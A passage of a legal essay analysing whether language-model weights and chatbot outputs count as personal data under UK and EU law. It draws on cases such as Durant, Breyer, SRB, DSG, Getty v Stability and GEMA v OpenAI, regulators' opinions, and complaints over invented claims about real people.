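In *Durant*, Auld LJ held that information is not personal data merely because a search for someone's name retrieves it. The rule is sensible for models too, so a relevant answer to a prompt containing someone's name is not necessarily personal data. If a user asked about the objector, a model that had retained the minutes might reproduce the committee's policy on rear extensions. That text would not relate to him just because his name prompted it.

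In *Durant*, the documents found under the claimant's name were mostly about a bank. By contrast, when a user enters a doctor's name and the model supplies the doctor's specialty, the answer is about the doctor, just as it would be if it came from a paper file.

Retrieval by name isn't necessary either. In the experiment with invented chat logs, the best model was much better at finding a username from a description of someone's personality than at finding the description from the username. Information that a model outputs only in response to a description can still be about the person described. Retrieval by name is therefore useful evidence that the weights hold information connected with a person, but a court would still have to examine the information retrieved.

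On balance, the stronger argument is that weights pass the test in part. Some of the information in a large model's weights very probably relates to particular people, mainly those about whom the web repeats the same facts, but most of the file relates to nobody. The weights most likely hold nothing recoverable about a private person who appears on one or two pages, but showing this requires more evidence than the fact that the file consists of numbers.

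### What copyright courts have found inside models

In November 2025, two courts ruled a week apart on whether a model contains the works its developer trained it on, and they appeared to reach opposite conclusions.

The English case was *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Stability had trained its image generator outside the United Kingdom, so Getty withdrew its main copyright claim during the trial. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) notes that the court therefore never decided whether training on copyright works without a licence is an infringement. Getty's remaining argument was that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into the country.

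Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an "article" under the copyright statute, but held that the model in this case was not an infringing copy. She described the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" (quoted in Wiggin, 2025). According to Sidley's *The UK’s First Copyright vs. AI Decision*, she also held that using infringing copies to make something does not make it a copy.

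This finding supports the view that weights relate to nobody less strongly than it seems to, because Getty had never argued otherwise. Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI Getty granted permission to appeal* explains that Getty did not claim that the model was itself a copy or had copies stored within it, so the judge did not have to resolve a dispute about memorisation. An expert report in the case, which Creative Bloq's *Is the Getty vs Stability AI ruling the final blow to artists?* quotes, also said that such models learn the statistics of patterns instead of storing their training data. Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, describes the finding as one made on the evidence. Proof that a model could reproduce particular photographs might have led to a different finding.

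In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal, as Popple and Acton (2026) report. Chambers and Partners' *Copyright and AI remain in focus for 2026* quotes her view that "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" on the meaning of "infringing copy". No judgment on the appeal appears to have been reported by early December 2026. Even a win for Getty would reveal little about whether weights are personal data. A key question on appeal is whether an article has to store a copy to be an infringing copy. If the court decides that it does not, Getty could win without proving that the weights store anything.

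The German case, *GEMA v OpenAI*, did depend on memorisation. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced them largely correctly in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models did not store specific training data and that their parameters reflected only what the models had learned from the training data as a whole.

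The Munich Regional Court disagreed. It compared the outputs with the lyrics in the training data and decided that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It therefore found that the models contained the lyrics in a reproducible form, and held that this was a reproduction under copyright law. The court considered it irrelevant that the models held the lyrics only as probability values, because a copy can exist even if people need technical means to perceive it. The ruling was open to appeal when issued.

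The two decisions conflict less than their results suggest, because a court could accept both findings of fact. One case concerned an image generator that the claimant did not allege stored pictures, and the other concerned text models that had reproduced song lyrics. The judges' descriptions of weights are harder to reconcile. The Munich court's is more convincing, at least for text, because it explained the evidence that the models had retained something specific. Its reasoning about probability values also applies to personal data, since it answers the objection that weights contain nothing if they only make certain words likely.

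The rest of the reasoning in these cases carries over less well to data protection, because copyright protects an author's expression and not the facts. The Munich court counted it as memorisation only when a model took over the training text completely, not when it only took information from it. Data protection concerns the information itself, so a model that has learned the doctor's specialty from forty directories can hold the doctor's personal data even if it can't reproduce a sentence from any of them. Nor does a model hold personal data merely because it can recite a song about clouds.

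The Munich court's method of proof is also harder to apply to short facts, because a model could easily describe a doctor correctly as a general practitioner by chance.

### Network data and the journalist's phone

An Australian dispute closer to *Durant* concerned whether data that a company generates to run a service is about the person who uses it. In 2013 Ben Grubb, a technology journalist, asked the telephone company Telstra for all the metadata it held about his mobile phone service. Telstra eventually gave him some of it, such as records of his outgoing calls, but refused him certain network data, including IP addresses and some information about the cell towers his phone had used. The Australian statute defined personal information as information "about an individual" whose identity was apparent or reasonably ascertainable.

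The Privacy Commissioner decided in Grubb's favour in May 2015, mainly because Telstra could identify him by matching the network data with its other records. Telstra appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal and won that December. Deputy President Stephanie Forgie compared the data to the service records of her car. She reasoned that a garage could trace those records to her, but they were about the car and its repairs. Likewise, she thought the network data was about how Telstra delivered calls and messages, not about Grubb.

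The Commissioner took the case to the Full Federal Court and lost in January 2017, in *Privacy Commissioner v Telstra*. The appeal concerned only whether the words "about an individual" impose a requirement beyond identifiability, and the court held that they do. This agrees with Buxton LJ's view in *Durant* that "relate to" is a separate limit. The judges did not decide whether Forgie had classified the network data correctly.

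A developer could borrow Forgie's reasoning and argue that weights, like network data, exist to make a service work and are only incidentally connected with any particular person. But weights that yield the doctor's specialty provide information about the doctor, whereas a car's service record contains information about the car and can merely be traced to its owner. The Federal Court also said that information can have more than one subject, so showing that weights are about language doesn't show that none of the information in them is about people.

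Forgie's approach would be difficult to follow in the United Kingdom in any case. She relied heavily on why Telstra had generated the data. Ashley's barrister used the same idea to argue for the opposite result, saying that everything in HMRC's enquiry was about him because HMRC had carried it out to decide what he owed. Both inferred what a piece of information was about from the purpose of the wider exercise. Under *Nowak*, information can be linked to a person by its purpose, but its content or effect can also be enough on its own. A record of which cell tower Grubb's phone was using at a given time would probably relate to him, because it shows roughly where he was.

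The two laws also differ in wording, and "about" is arguably narrower than "relating to". In 2023 the Australian government agreed in principle to replace "about" with "relating to".

For weights, the most useful part of the Federal Court's judgment is its remark that an item may not be about a person on its own but may be in combination with other items. The software that runs a model can be treated as one of those other items. A developer who has the weights also has the software, and the weights would be useless without it, so it makes sense to consider the two together. A prompt is different, because somebody has to think of it. Anyone who wants the doctor's specialty can ask for it by name, but extracting what little the weights might retain about the objector could take a prompt that only someone who had the minutes would write.

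## Whether people can be identified from the weights

The Court of Appeal did not have to decide in *Durant* when a person counts as identifiable, because the FSA knew who Michael Durant was. Regulators and scholars who disagree about whether AI model weights are personal data mostly disagree about how easily someone could use the weights to get information about a particular person. *Durant* contains no test for this, but one remark in the judgment is useful.

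### Starting from a name

Identification usually starts with information and leads to a person, as when someone tries to work out who made the card payments on a list without names. In paragraph 78 of *Durant*, Buxton LJ observed that a person's identity sometimes leads to the information instead. Anyone looking for the FSA's papers on Durant would have started with his name and turned to the divider labelled with it.

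If a user asks a chatbot where Helen Marsh works, a developer might argue that the weights don't identify anyone, because the user identified her by name before the model computed anything.

This argument fails because Article 4(1) covers information relating to "an identified or identifiable" person, and the information need not identify the person by itself. If a clinic keeps test results in numbered envelopes and a separate list matches the numbers to patients, the results relate to identifiable people even though no envelope has a name on it. The 1998 Act also allowed for identification using other information that the controller held or was likely to obtain, and the name in a prompt is information of this kind.

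A name alone may not be enough to identify someone. Suppose fifty women in Britain are called Helen Marsh. If the weights associate the name with a dental nurse in Kettering, the job and town together probably single out one of them. If the weights associate it only with nursing, several of the fifty may fit, and the user would need more information to tell which one the model has described. A model may also have merged two namesakes and give one woman's job with the other's town.

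Researchers who extract training data in bulk work in the usual direction, from information to identity. They prompt the model until it reproduces passages it has memorised, then see whom the passages mention, without having chosen a person beforehand. An email signature identifies its author immediately, but identifying the author of an anonymous forum post might take an hour of searching the web.

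### Which means are realistic

The standard comes from recital 26 of the GDPR, one of the explanatory paragraphs before its articles. It covers all the means "reasonably likely to be used" by the controller or another person, given the cost, the time required and how technology is developing.

The Court of Justice applied this standard, under the 1995 Directive, in *Breyer* (2016). German government websites had logged visitors' IP addresses, and only the visitors' internet providers could match those addresses to names. The court held that the addresses could be personal data, because German law appeared to give the website operator legal channels for getting the names, for example after a cyberattack. It added that a means is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it, or if it takes so much time, cost and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant.

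In its guidance on anonymisation, the ICO suggests imagining a "motivated intruder". This is a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone and can use the internet and public records, but has no specialist hacking skills and will not commit burglary.

Such a person can type a name into a chatbot. If the model gives a doctor's specialty and town in answer to a plain question, getting those details takes a few seconds and costs almost nothing. The standard is easily met for facts that a model produces this readily.

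Weakly retained facts are harder to assess. Suppose a model, asked what Helen Marsh does for a living, answers "dental nurse" once in every 1,000 attempts. Someone who asks 3,000 times has about a 95% chance of seeing the right answer at least once. But he will also see "teacher" and "accountant", perhaps far more often, and he can't tell which is correct. If he checks the answers against her employer's website, he hardly needs the model. Asking repeatedly therefore doesn't make a short fact available unless the model gives it clearly more often than the alternatives.

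Someone who has the weights is better placed to identify a person than a chatbot user is. They can read the model's probabilities directly and compare them with those for similar names, which may reveal that "dental nurse" is unusually likely for one woman's name. This takes some technical skill, although existing software can automate much of the process.

Long passages don't have this problem, because a model that twice produces the same paragraph containing a name, an address and a telephone number has probably memorised it. Extraction can also be inexpensive. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data from ChatGPT for about $200 in queries. That figure is a poor guide to the cost of finding information about a particular person, such as Helen Marsh, because the researchers took whatever the model produced.

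The reference to developing technology matters more for weights than for most data. A developer can't recall a file it has published, and an extraction method invented next year will work on every copy people have kept.

### Whose means count

The recital covers the means of "another person" as well as the controller's, but it is unclear which other people count. If anyone's means count, coded data that one hospital can decode is personal data no matter who holds it, but if only the holder's means count, the same file can be personal data for one company and not for another.

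The Court of Justice addressed this in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had taken charge of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. It invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. It then sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with the names replaced by codes that only the SRB could match to people. Several people complained that the SRB hadn't told them Deloitte would receive their data, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, agreed with them. The EU's General Court annulled the EDPS's decision.

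The Court of Justice set aside the General Court's judgment and sent the case back. It held that coded data might not be personal data for a recipient if the safeguards actually prevent that recipient from identifying the people, including by combining the data with other sources. But the SRB's duty to tell commenters who would receive their data arose when it collected the comments, so the court assessed that duty from the position of the SRB, which could identify everyone.

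The court also held that a personal opinion is necessarily closely linked to the person who expresses it, so the EDPS had not needed to examine the comments' content, purpose or effect. On that view, the parts of Durant's letters that gave his opinion of Barclays would relate to him, though Buxton LJ thought otherwise.

*SRB* came too late to bind any UK court, but it influenced the Court of Appeal five months later in *DSG Retail Limited v The Information Commissioner* (2026). According to Inside Privacy, the law firm Covington's blog, attackers had installed malware on the tills of DSG, the company behind Currys, and collected details of more than 5.6 million payment cards over nine months in 2017 and 2018. Most of the records contained only the 16-digit card number and expiry date, though a small subset included cardholders' names.

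The ICO fined DSG £500,000 for poor security. The First-tier Tribunal halved the fine but agreed that DSG had broken the law. The Upper Tribunal then ruled for DSG. It reasoned that the security duty covers only personal data and that the attackers could not link the card numbers to particular people, so DSG had no duty to protect those numbers from them.

The Court of Appeal reversed this ruling. It held that a controller must protect whatever is personal data from its own perspective, whether or not it would be personal data in an attacker's hands. Inside Privacy sets out several reasons that the court gave:

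- The duty comes from the relationship between the controller and the person whose data it holds, and it begins before any outsider gets involved. The court compared it with the SRB's duty to inform people.
- Parliament was unlikely to have meant, without saying so, that controllers could leave part of people's data unprotected.
- An attacker who interferes with data can do harm without knowing whose it is.
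- Controllers can't sensibly predict whether an attacker will manage to identify people by piecing together scraps from different sources.

The court in *DSG* distinguished *Common Services Agency*, a 2008 House of Lords case about a freedom of information request for childhood leukaemia figures in small areas of Scotland, because that case concerned a new set of information that the agency would make anonymous and then deliberately disclose, whereas *DSG* concerned the theft of the original data.

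The two cases suggest different approaches to weights. Training creates a new file, and a developer that publishes it discloses it deliberately, as in the Scottish case. That suggests asking what the public could learn from the file. But the Scottish agency had a method for disguising the small numbers that might have revealed a child's illness. Ordinary training has no such step, so a developer can't treat the file as anonymous just because it is new.

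In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a version of the relative approach into the GDPR, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was itself reasonably likely to use. The information would not become personal data for that organisation merely because a later recipient might be able to identify the person. The abandoned British bill on data protection would also have limited whose means of identification count, but it would have included recipients whom the controller ought to have foreseen.

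In a joint opinion in February 2026, the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, opposed the Commission's change. They argued that it went well beyond what the Court of Justice had decided and would narrow the concept of personal data. The proposal would need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states to become law, and it would not alter the UK GDPR. It would probably make less difference to weights than to coded databases, because an organisation with a working model can identify people by typing in their names.

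### A developer, a company with downloaded weights and a thief

Suppose a developer trains a model, keeps the training data and publishes the weights, which a company downloads to sort its invoices. A thief steals the weights of a second, unpublished model from the same developer. The developer's position differs less from those of the company and the thief than the SRB's did from Deloitte's, because the most useful thing to have when looking for information about someone in a model is their name, which anyone can have.

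| Information in the weights | Developer with the training data | Company with downloaded weights | Thief with only the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fact that the model gives in answer to a name | Can identify the person | Can identify the person | Can identify the person |
| A memorised passage that describes someone without a name | Can search the training data for the source | May find the person through a web search | May find the person through a web search |
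| A statistical trace of a record | Can test for it with the original record | Can test for it only with a copy of the record | Can test for it only with a copy of the record |

The developer has more ways to identify people than anyone else. If the model reproduces a description of an unnamed patient, the developer can search the training data for the original page and look for a name on it. Deleting the training data would prevent this search. However, if the model can give a named doctor's specialty, that doctor would still be identifiable, because the developer could ask the model about them.

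Filters do not change the developer's position much either. Nolte and colleagues suggest that developers might screen users' prompts, tune models to refuse some requests and remove personal details from outputs. If these measures reliably stop a chat service from answering questions about private people, its users may have no realistic way to get the information. But the developer can run the same model without the filters, and under the reasoning in *DSG* its own duties depend on what it can do.

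Deloitte received coded comments and had no access to the list that would decode them. The company with the downloaded weights similarly has no access to the training data, but it doesn't need the data to ask the model about a named person. It also has the whole model on its own computers, where the developer's filters don't apply and where it can reverse some of the tuning that makes a model refuse requests.

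Even if the company only sorts invoices and would never ask about a doctor, asking the model is probably still a means "reasonably likely to be used", though the wording leaves some room to argue otherwise. In *Breyer*, the website operator had no plan to identify ordinary visitors, and the court looked instead at whether it had a lawful and practical way of doing so. The company has a stronger argument about information that only a determined expert could extract, because it has no reason to spend weeks on that. The developer offered the file to everybody, so it has to consider the expert too.

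Under *DSG*, a developer can't defend poor security by arguing that a thief would not know whom the information was about. Someone who stole weights could often find out anyway, unlike the attackers in *DSG*, who had only card numbers. But the ruling requires a controller to protect what is personal data in its own hands, and it does not turn weights into personal data if nothing about anyone can be recovered from them.

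### Denmark and Hamburg

The best-known statements that language models contain no personal data come from the Danish regulator in 2023 and the Hamburg regulator in 2024. Denmark's comparison of a model with a statistical report concerns whether people can be identified, as well as what the weights relate to. People can't usually find an individual in an average, but they sometimes can when the numbers are small, which is why the Scottish leukaemia figures caused a dispute. If a village had one case in one year, the statistic was about one child. So even on the Danish comparison, somebody would have to check whether a particular model contained information that could be traced to one person in the same way.

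The Hamburg regulator gave more detailed reasons in a discussion paper. It argued that tokens and the correlations between them do not identify anyone, unlike an IP address or a vehicle identification number. It also argued that a correct answer about a person does not prove that the model stores that person's data, because a model can produce a true statement by combining likely words. It thought that attacks to extract training data generally take disproportionate effort. In its view, people could still use their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not over the stored model.

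The point about effort is the strongest of these. It fits the evidence on email addresses and telephone numbers, which models rarely reproduced unless the prompt contained much of the answer. For most private people, Hamburg's conclusion may well be right, but no attack is needed to obtain information that a model readily gives in response to an ordinary question. Hamburg was also right that one correct answer proves little, but a model that consistently gives correct dates of birth for famous people is not getting them right by luck.

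Nolte and colleagues reject the Danish and Hamburg view. One of their replies addresses the objection that models give probabilistic and often wrong answers. They argue that data need not be fully accurate to be personal data, since a blurred photograph or a partly incorrect description can still reveal who someone is. This is correct, but it does not help with an output that is merely a guess, because a guess reveals nothing the weights had retained about the person.

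They also suspect that worries about the burden on developers drive the Danish and Hamburg view. Even if they are right, Hamburg's claims about tokens and extraction are factual and need a factual reply.

### The European Data Protection Board

Ireland's regulator asked the EDPB for a common position, and in December 2024 the board adopted *Opinion 28/2024*. The board concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. In its view, some never are, because their makers designed them to provide information about people in the training data. One example is a model tuned on recordings of one woman's voice so that it can imitate her.

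For other models, the board thought regulators should decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous if two things are both very unlikely, taking account of all the means reasonably likely to be used:

1. that someone could directly extract personal data about the people whose data the developer used in training, including by probabilistic methods;
2. that someone could obtain such data from the model by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident.

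The board said the likelihood must be "insignificant", the word the Court of Justice used in *Breyer*, but gave no figure. It told regulators to consider the training data, the model's design, the setting in which the developer releases it, what other information people might have, and the cost and time involved. A model that anyone can use online needs more testing than one that only a company's employees can use.

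The developer has to produce evidence that the model is anonymous. The board listed what a regulator might check, including how the developer chose its sources, whether it removed identifying details before training, and whether it used techniques that limit how much a model can learn from any one record. It also expected the developer to test the model against known attacks, such as attempts to make it reproduce its training data or reveal whether that data included a particular record. If the documents do not show that the model is anonymous, the regulator can conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

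This method is better than either blanket answer because it depends on evidence about the particular model. Its weakness is that it produces one verdict for the whole file. Almost any large chatbot will fail the query test because it can give a prime minister's date of birth, but that does not show whether the weights contain Helen Marsh's data.

The board said that models are not automatically anonymous, which leaves open how many are. Nolte and colleagues read the opinion as implying that most models trained on personal data must count as personal data. They also say a model is anonymous only if it is impossible to single people out, link records about them or infer information about them from it. The board treated meeting that standard as one way to show anonymity, but also allowed a developer whose model falls short to show that the remaining risk is insignificant.

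### The case that some models are personal data

Nolte and colleagues argue that if someone can retrieve memorised personal data from a model by means they are reasonably likely to use, the model itself is personal data. Anyone who stores, downloads, shares or adjusts it is then processing personal data.

The paper cites earlier support for this argument from Veale and colleagues, who suggested in 2018 that personal data in a model resembles pseudonymised data, which can be attributed to a person only with additional information. It also cites scholars who disagree, including Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) and Leiser and Dechesne (2020), who argue that models in general are not personal data.

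The comparison with pseudonymised data is weaker now than when it was made. It relied on the rule that such data is still personal data. Since *SRB*, that is certain only for an organisation that has the additional information needed to identify people, or can realistically get it. For weights this may not matter much, because the additional information is often no more than a name. It does matter for passages that describe people without naming them, because someone who has the weights but not the training data may be unable to identify them.

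The paper also concludes that a model containing some personal data is itself personal data. This overlooks the difference between the file and the information about one person in it. For instance, the paper suggests that even weights linked to frequent phrases may be personal data. That seems too broad. If a phrase is frequent because thousands of people use it, the weights linked to it don't single out any of those people.

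They also cite their experiment in editing a model's answer about the US president as proof that the model stores personal data. The experiment does not show how easily someone could identify a less famous person.

Nolte and colleagues do not cite *Durant*, and neither the EDPB nor the Hamburg regulator relied on it, which is unsurprising in work on EU law. Yet part of Hamburg's argument comes close to Auld LJ's notion of focus. The regulator's claim that fragments of words carry no information aimed at an individual concerns whether weights relate to people. Only its argument about the effort of extraction concerns identification. The two arguments call for different evidence. Better extraction methods could defeat the argument about effort within a year, but they would not make a pattern of English grammar relate to anyone.

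### The British regulator

In its *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024), published a week before the EDPB's opinion, the ICO rejected the blanket view that AI models contain no personal data. Some developers had told it that their models do not store such data. In a section on misconceptions, the ICO noted that its guidance had accepted since 2020 that AI models can contain personal data. It said a generative model may embed training data in a form that people can retrieve, which might matter especially for models anyone can download, and that this risk needed more research.

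The ICO agreed with the EDPB that some models can contain personal data, but it gave developers no comparable list of criteria for showing that theirs do not. Slaughter and May pointed out in *ICO Gen AI consultation response* that the ICO's position applies directly only in the UK, while companies often use the same AI system across Europe, and called the extent of the divergence "one to watch".

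The ICO's view is hardly controversial for some kinds of model. Nolte and colleagues give the example of k-nearest neighbours, which classifies a new case by comparing it with stored ones. If the stored cases are patients' records, anyone who receives the model also receives the records. Language models are harder to assess because they don't contain a set of stored records like this.

The regulator returned to the subject on 8 October 2026 in its report *Building trust and transparency into generative AI development*. The Information Commission had taken over from the ICO on 30 September, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

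The report followed the regulator's work with ten developers, namely Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. "Models and personal data" was one of its five topics, as Jameson notes, along with transparency, lawful basis, people's rights and special category data, which is the legal term for sensitive information such as health records. Poireault (2026), in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*, lists what the regulator requires of developers that process personal data to train models:

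- identify a lawful basis for the processing;
- give people meaningful information about it;
- enable people to exercise their rights;
- show that their safeguards materially reduce risk.

These demands start from training, where developers plainly handle personal data, so the regulator can enforce most of them without deciding whether the finished weights are personal data too. The commitments it obtained are of the same kind. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* gives as examples Anthropic's fuller explanation to people who don't use its products of why it processes their data at each stage of developing a model, and Apple's promise to document the purposes of its training data and the filters it applies. The demand about rights is the most likely to require a decision about the weights, because a developer that receives a request has to decide whether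 to look for the person there as well as in the training data.

Poireault reports that the regulator is also concerned about a growing number of reports showing that training data can be extracted. This data may include email signatures, passwords and API keys, the codes that let one program use another. This matters for the standard in recital 26, since a method that researchers have published and repeated becomes harder to dismiss as unrealistic. Unlike an email signature, which names a person, a password with no username beside it may be dangerous to leak without identifying anybody.

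According to Privacy Laws & Business, the regulator acknowledged that current training practices "present technical challenges" for compliance with data protection law, and said it was raising "these boundaries of the law" with the government. This suggests the regulator doubts that guidance alone can solve the problem. The government could change developers' obligations or the definition of personal data. Until it does, a developer that wants to treat its weights as anonymous would be wise to run the tests the EDPB described, even though the board's opinion is not binding in the UK.

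## The test applied to outputs

An output is easier to test than the weights behind it, because anyone can read the information it contains without running an experiment. If a chat service answers that Helen Marsh is a dental nurse in Kettering, the answer names her, which usually helps to identify her. A court can also assess the answer one sentence at a time. It makes no difference if the answer disappears when the user closes the window. Nolte and colleagues point out that the law covers any operation on personal data, and its examples include retrieval, use and disclosure.

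### Six outputs

Suppose a chat service produces the following six texts in a day. The results below concern whether each text relates to a real person.

The service replies that Helen Marsh is a dental nurse in Kettering who qualified in 2009 and has two sons. The reply is biographical, she is its focus, and its content is about her, so it relates to her under all the tests.

A model asked for a sample business email might reproduce a real signature giving Helen Marsh's name, job title and direct telephone number. The signature contains little biographical information, but every line focuses on her. It passes *Durant* if either notion is enough, but may fail if both are necessary. Under the later test it is plainly about her, as the officials' names were about them in *Edem*.

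A user asks a model about a meeting of a patients' forum, and the model lists the twelve people who attended. The focus is the meeting, and attending it has no personal connotations, so this is the kind of mention that Auld LJ wanted to exclude in Durant. Under the later test, the list is personal data because its content links to each attendee by recording something they did. Both tests would treat the list as personal data if the meeting had been a support group for people with a drinking problem, because attendance would then reveal something significant about each person's life.

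The service replies that a court convicted Helen Marsh in 2019 of stealing sedatives from her practice, but there was no such case. If false information can be personal data, the statement passes both tests. It would easily pass them if it were true, and she could lose a job over it either way.

A user signed in under his own name writes that he wakes at four every morning and has stopped seeing his friends, and the service replies that he may be depressed. The reply is biographical and focused on him, and he may act on it, so it is personal data under each test. The person concerned is the user, who may not appear in the training data. A reply saying only that early waking is a common symptom of depression would be about medicine, but a record that the service showed it to him because of his message would still relate to him.

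A user asks for a crime story, and the model writes one about a poisoner named Helen Marsh who lives in a lighthouse in Cornwall. A real Helen Marsh is a dental nurse in Kettering, but the story isn't about her, nobody will use it to judge her, and it is unlikely to affect her. It therefore does not relate to her under any of the tests. The result could change if the poisoner were also a dental nurse in Kettering, because readers who know the real woman might think the story is about her.

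| Output | *Durant* notions | Content, purpose or effect | Do the tests agree? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short biography | Relates to her | Relates to her, by content | Yes |
| Email signature | Relates to her if focus is enough | Relates to her, by content | Only on the looser reading of *Durant* |
| Name in attendance list | Does not relate to her | Relates to her, by content | No |
| False accusation | Relates to her | Relates to her, by content and effect | Yes |
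| Guess about the user's health | Relates to the user | Relates to the user, by content and effect | Yes |
| Fictional namesake | Does not relate to her | Does not relate to her | Yes, unless the details match |

The tests give different results only for outputs that reveal very little about anyone, but such outputs are common. For example, a company that uses a model to summarise its meetings produces attendance lists every day.

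### When the details are invented

Auld LJ described biographical information as going beyond the "recording" of a person's involvement in an event. A developer could rely on that word to argue that nobody can record a theft that never happened, so the false conviction is not part of Helen Marsh's biography.

The argument fails because the law requires controllers to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate personal data, and the Data Protection Act 2018 defines "inaccurate" as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact". If a statement had to be true to be personal data, this duty would never apply. Auld LJ's own reasoning leads to the same result, because he thought access should help people use their remedies, including correction. The false conviction is therefore biographically significant because of what it alleges about her. The regulator's example of the landlord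 who records a complaint against the wrong tenant rests on the same idea.

Since *Nowak*, an opinion about someone can be their personal data, but the accuracy rule concerns facts. The High Court's *Joseph Pacini & Anor v Dow Jones & Company Inc* (2024) quotes Mr Justice Warby's statement, in an earlier case against Google, that the rule does not extend to comment, opinion or evaluation. So the suggestion that the user may be depressed is his personal data even if it is wrong, but he can't show that it is inaccurate merely by finding a doctor who disagrees. If the service had told him that his doctor had already diagnosed depression, it would have made a false statement of fact. Chatbots often phrase guesses as facts, so a developer that does not want them judged as facts has to make the model word them as guesses.

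An invented detail relates to a real person when something else, either in the prompt or in the rest of the output, shows whom it is about. Suppose a model describes the life of Helen Marsh, an Arctic explorer born in 1931 who never existed. The account relates to no living person, even if a dental nurse in Kettering has the same name. But if the user asks about "Helen Marsh, the dental nurse in Kettering", and the model replies that she once crossed Greenland on skis, the prompt identifies her and the claim is false information about her.

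How accurate an output has to be depends on its use. Slaughter and May's *Am I hallucinating?* reports the ICO's view that a model writing storylines for a game need not produce accurate outputs, whereas accuracy is central when an organisation uses a model to make decisions about people. The ICO also distinguishes the legal duty of accuracy from statistical accuracy, which is how often a system gets things right. A service that is right 99% of the time can still falsely state that someone has a criminal conviction.

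### The complaints against OpenAI

Most of the formal complaints about invented details have come from noyb, a privacy campaign group in Vienna. It filed the first in April 2024, in Austria, after ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. Christakis writes in *AI Hallucinations and the GDPR* that people presume the figure was Max Schrems, the group's founder. A date of birth is about a person under any test, so the dispute concerned accuracy and access, including whether OpenAI had given the complainant all his data.

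noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records that the Austrian regulator tried to broker a settlement of the complaint, then decided in September 2024 that Austria should not handle the case alone. The Irish regulator, the Data Protection Commission (DPC), passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. It was still pending at the end of 2025.

The second complaint concerned a much more serious invention. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025) reports that Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this had happened. Dominic Preston, a journalist who covered the complaint, reported that the reply also correctly gave Holmen's home town and the number and gender of his children.

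Those true details make it hard to argue that the story was about a different Holmen or about no real person. In its complaint to the Norwegian regulator, noyb (2025) alleged that OpenAI had broken the accuracy principle. It wanted the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model to stop it producing such results. The DPC had become the lead authority by the end of June 2025, and noyb still listed the case as pending in about November 2026, some 20 months after filing it.

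Another Irish complaint, against an AI developer, ended by agreement. The DPC (2026) records that the developer found no instance of the person's verified email address in its training data and agreed to filter their verified personal data out of future training. The person raised no further objection, so the DPC treated the dispute as settled and did not need to rule on what a model's outputs or weights contain.

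The Italian authority, the Garante, went further than any other European regulator. In March 2023 it temporarily restricted ChatGPT's use of the personal data of people in Italy. One reason, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), was that some of ChatGPT's answers were false, which made the personal data involved inaccurate. The Garante apparently saw no difficulty in treating false outputs as personal data. In April 2023 it ordered OpenAI to give people in Italy, including those who had never used ChatGPT, a tool for correcting data about them that ChatGPT got wrong, or for deleting it if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI replied that it corrected mistakes where it could, for example through further training, and otherwise kept the personal information out of the outputs.

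In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. The fine covered five failures:

- OpenAI could not show that it had identified a lawful basis for training before it started.
- Its privacy information was inadequate.
- It had no system for checking users' ages.
- It had not notified the Garante of a data breach in March 2023.
- It had not run the public information campaign that the Garante had ordered.

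Inaccurate answers were not on this list, so the fine was never a ruling that an invented statement breaks the law.

OpenAI challenged the decision, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled it in full. Under the GDPR, a company with an establishment in the EU deals mainly with the regulator of the country where that establishment is based. In February 2024, nine months before the fine, the Irish regulator (DPC) had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment. The court held that the Garante should have passed the case to the DPC then, and therefore did not examine OpenAI's other nine grounds.

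*Establish, Then Escape?* criticises the ruling because it may leave Ireland with no power over breaches that ended before OpenAI had an office there. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that the annulled decision was the only final one in Europe about ChatGPT's launch. Regulators in Poland, France and Spain had also opened investigations, but none had published a final decision by March 2026. The Polish investigation began after a security researcher complained about invented biographical details.

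Courts have therefore neither upheld nor rejected the Garante's position that a false answer can be inaccurate personal data. The position is probably right, because it follows from the wording of the accuracy principle. It remains unclear how much correction a regulator can demand when the developer cannot guarantee the model's future outputs.

### How an English court fixes the meaning of an answer

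An English court has to decide what words mean before it can decide whether they are inaccurate. The leading example is *Pacini*, in which two investment bankers, Joseph Pacini and Carsten Geyer, sued the publisher of the Wall Street Journal over articles from 2017 and 2018 that were still on its website. The articles described a dispute about who had funded the bankers' former firm. The bankers relied only on data protection law, and A&O Shearman's *English court determines the “meaning” of personal data* describes the result as the first English ruling on the meaning of personal data in such a claim.

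The judge, Richard Spearman KC, used a method from libel law. He looked for the single meaning that a hypothetical reasonable reader would take from each part when reading the whole article. The publisher's intention is irrelevant under this method. He also applied the "repetition rule", under which a publisher that repeats someone's allegation can't defend itself merely by proving that the person made it.

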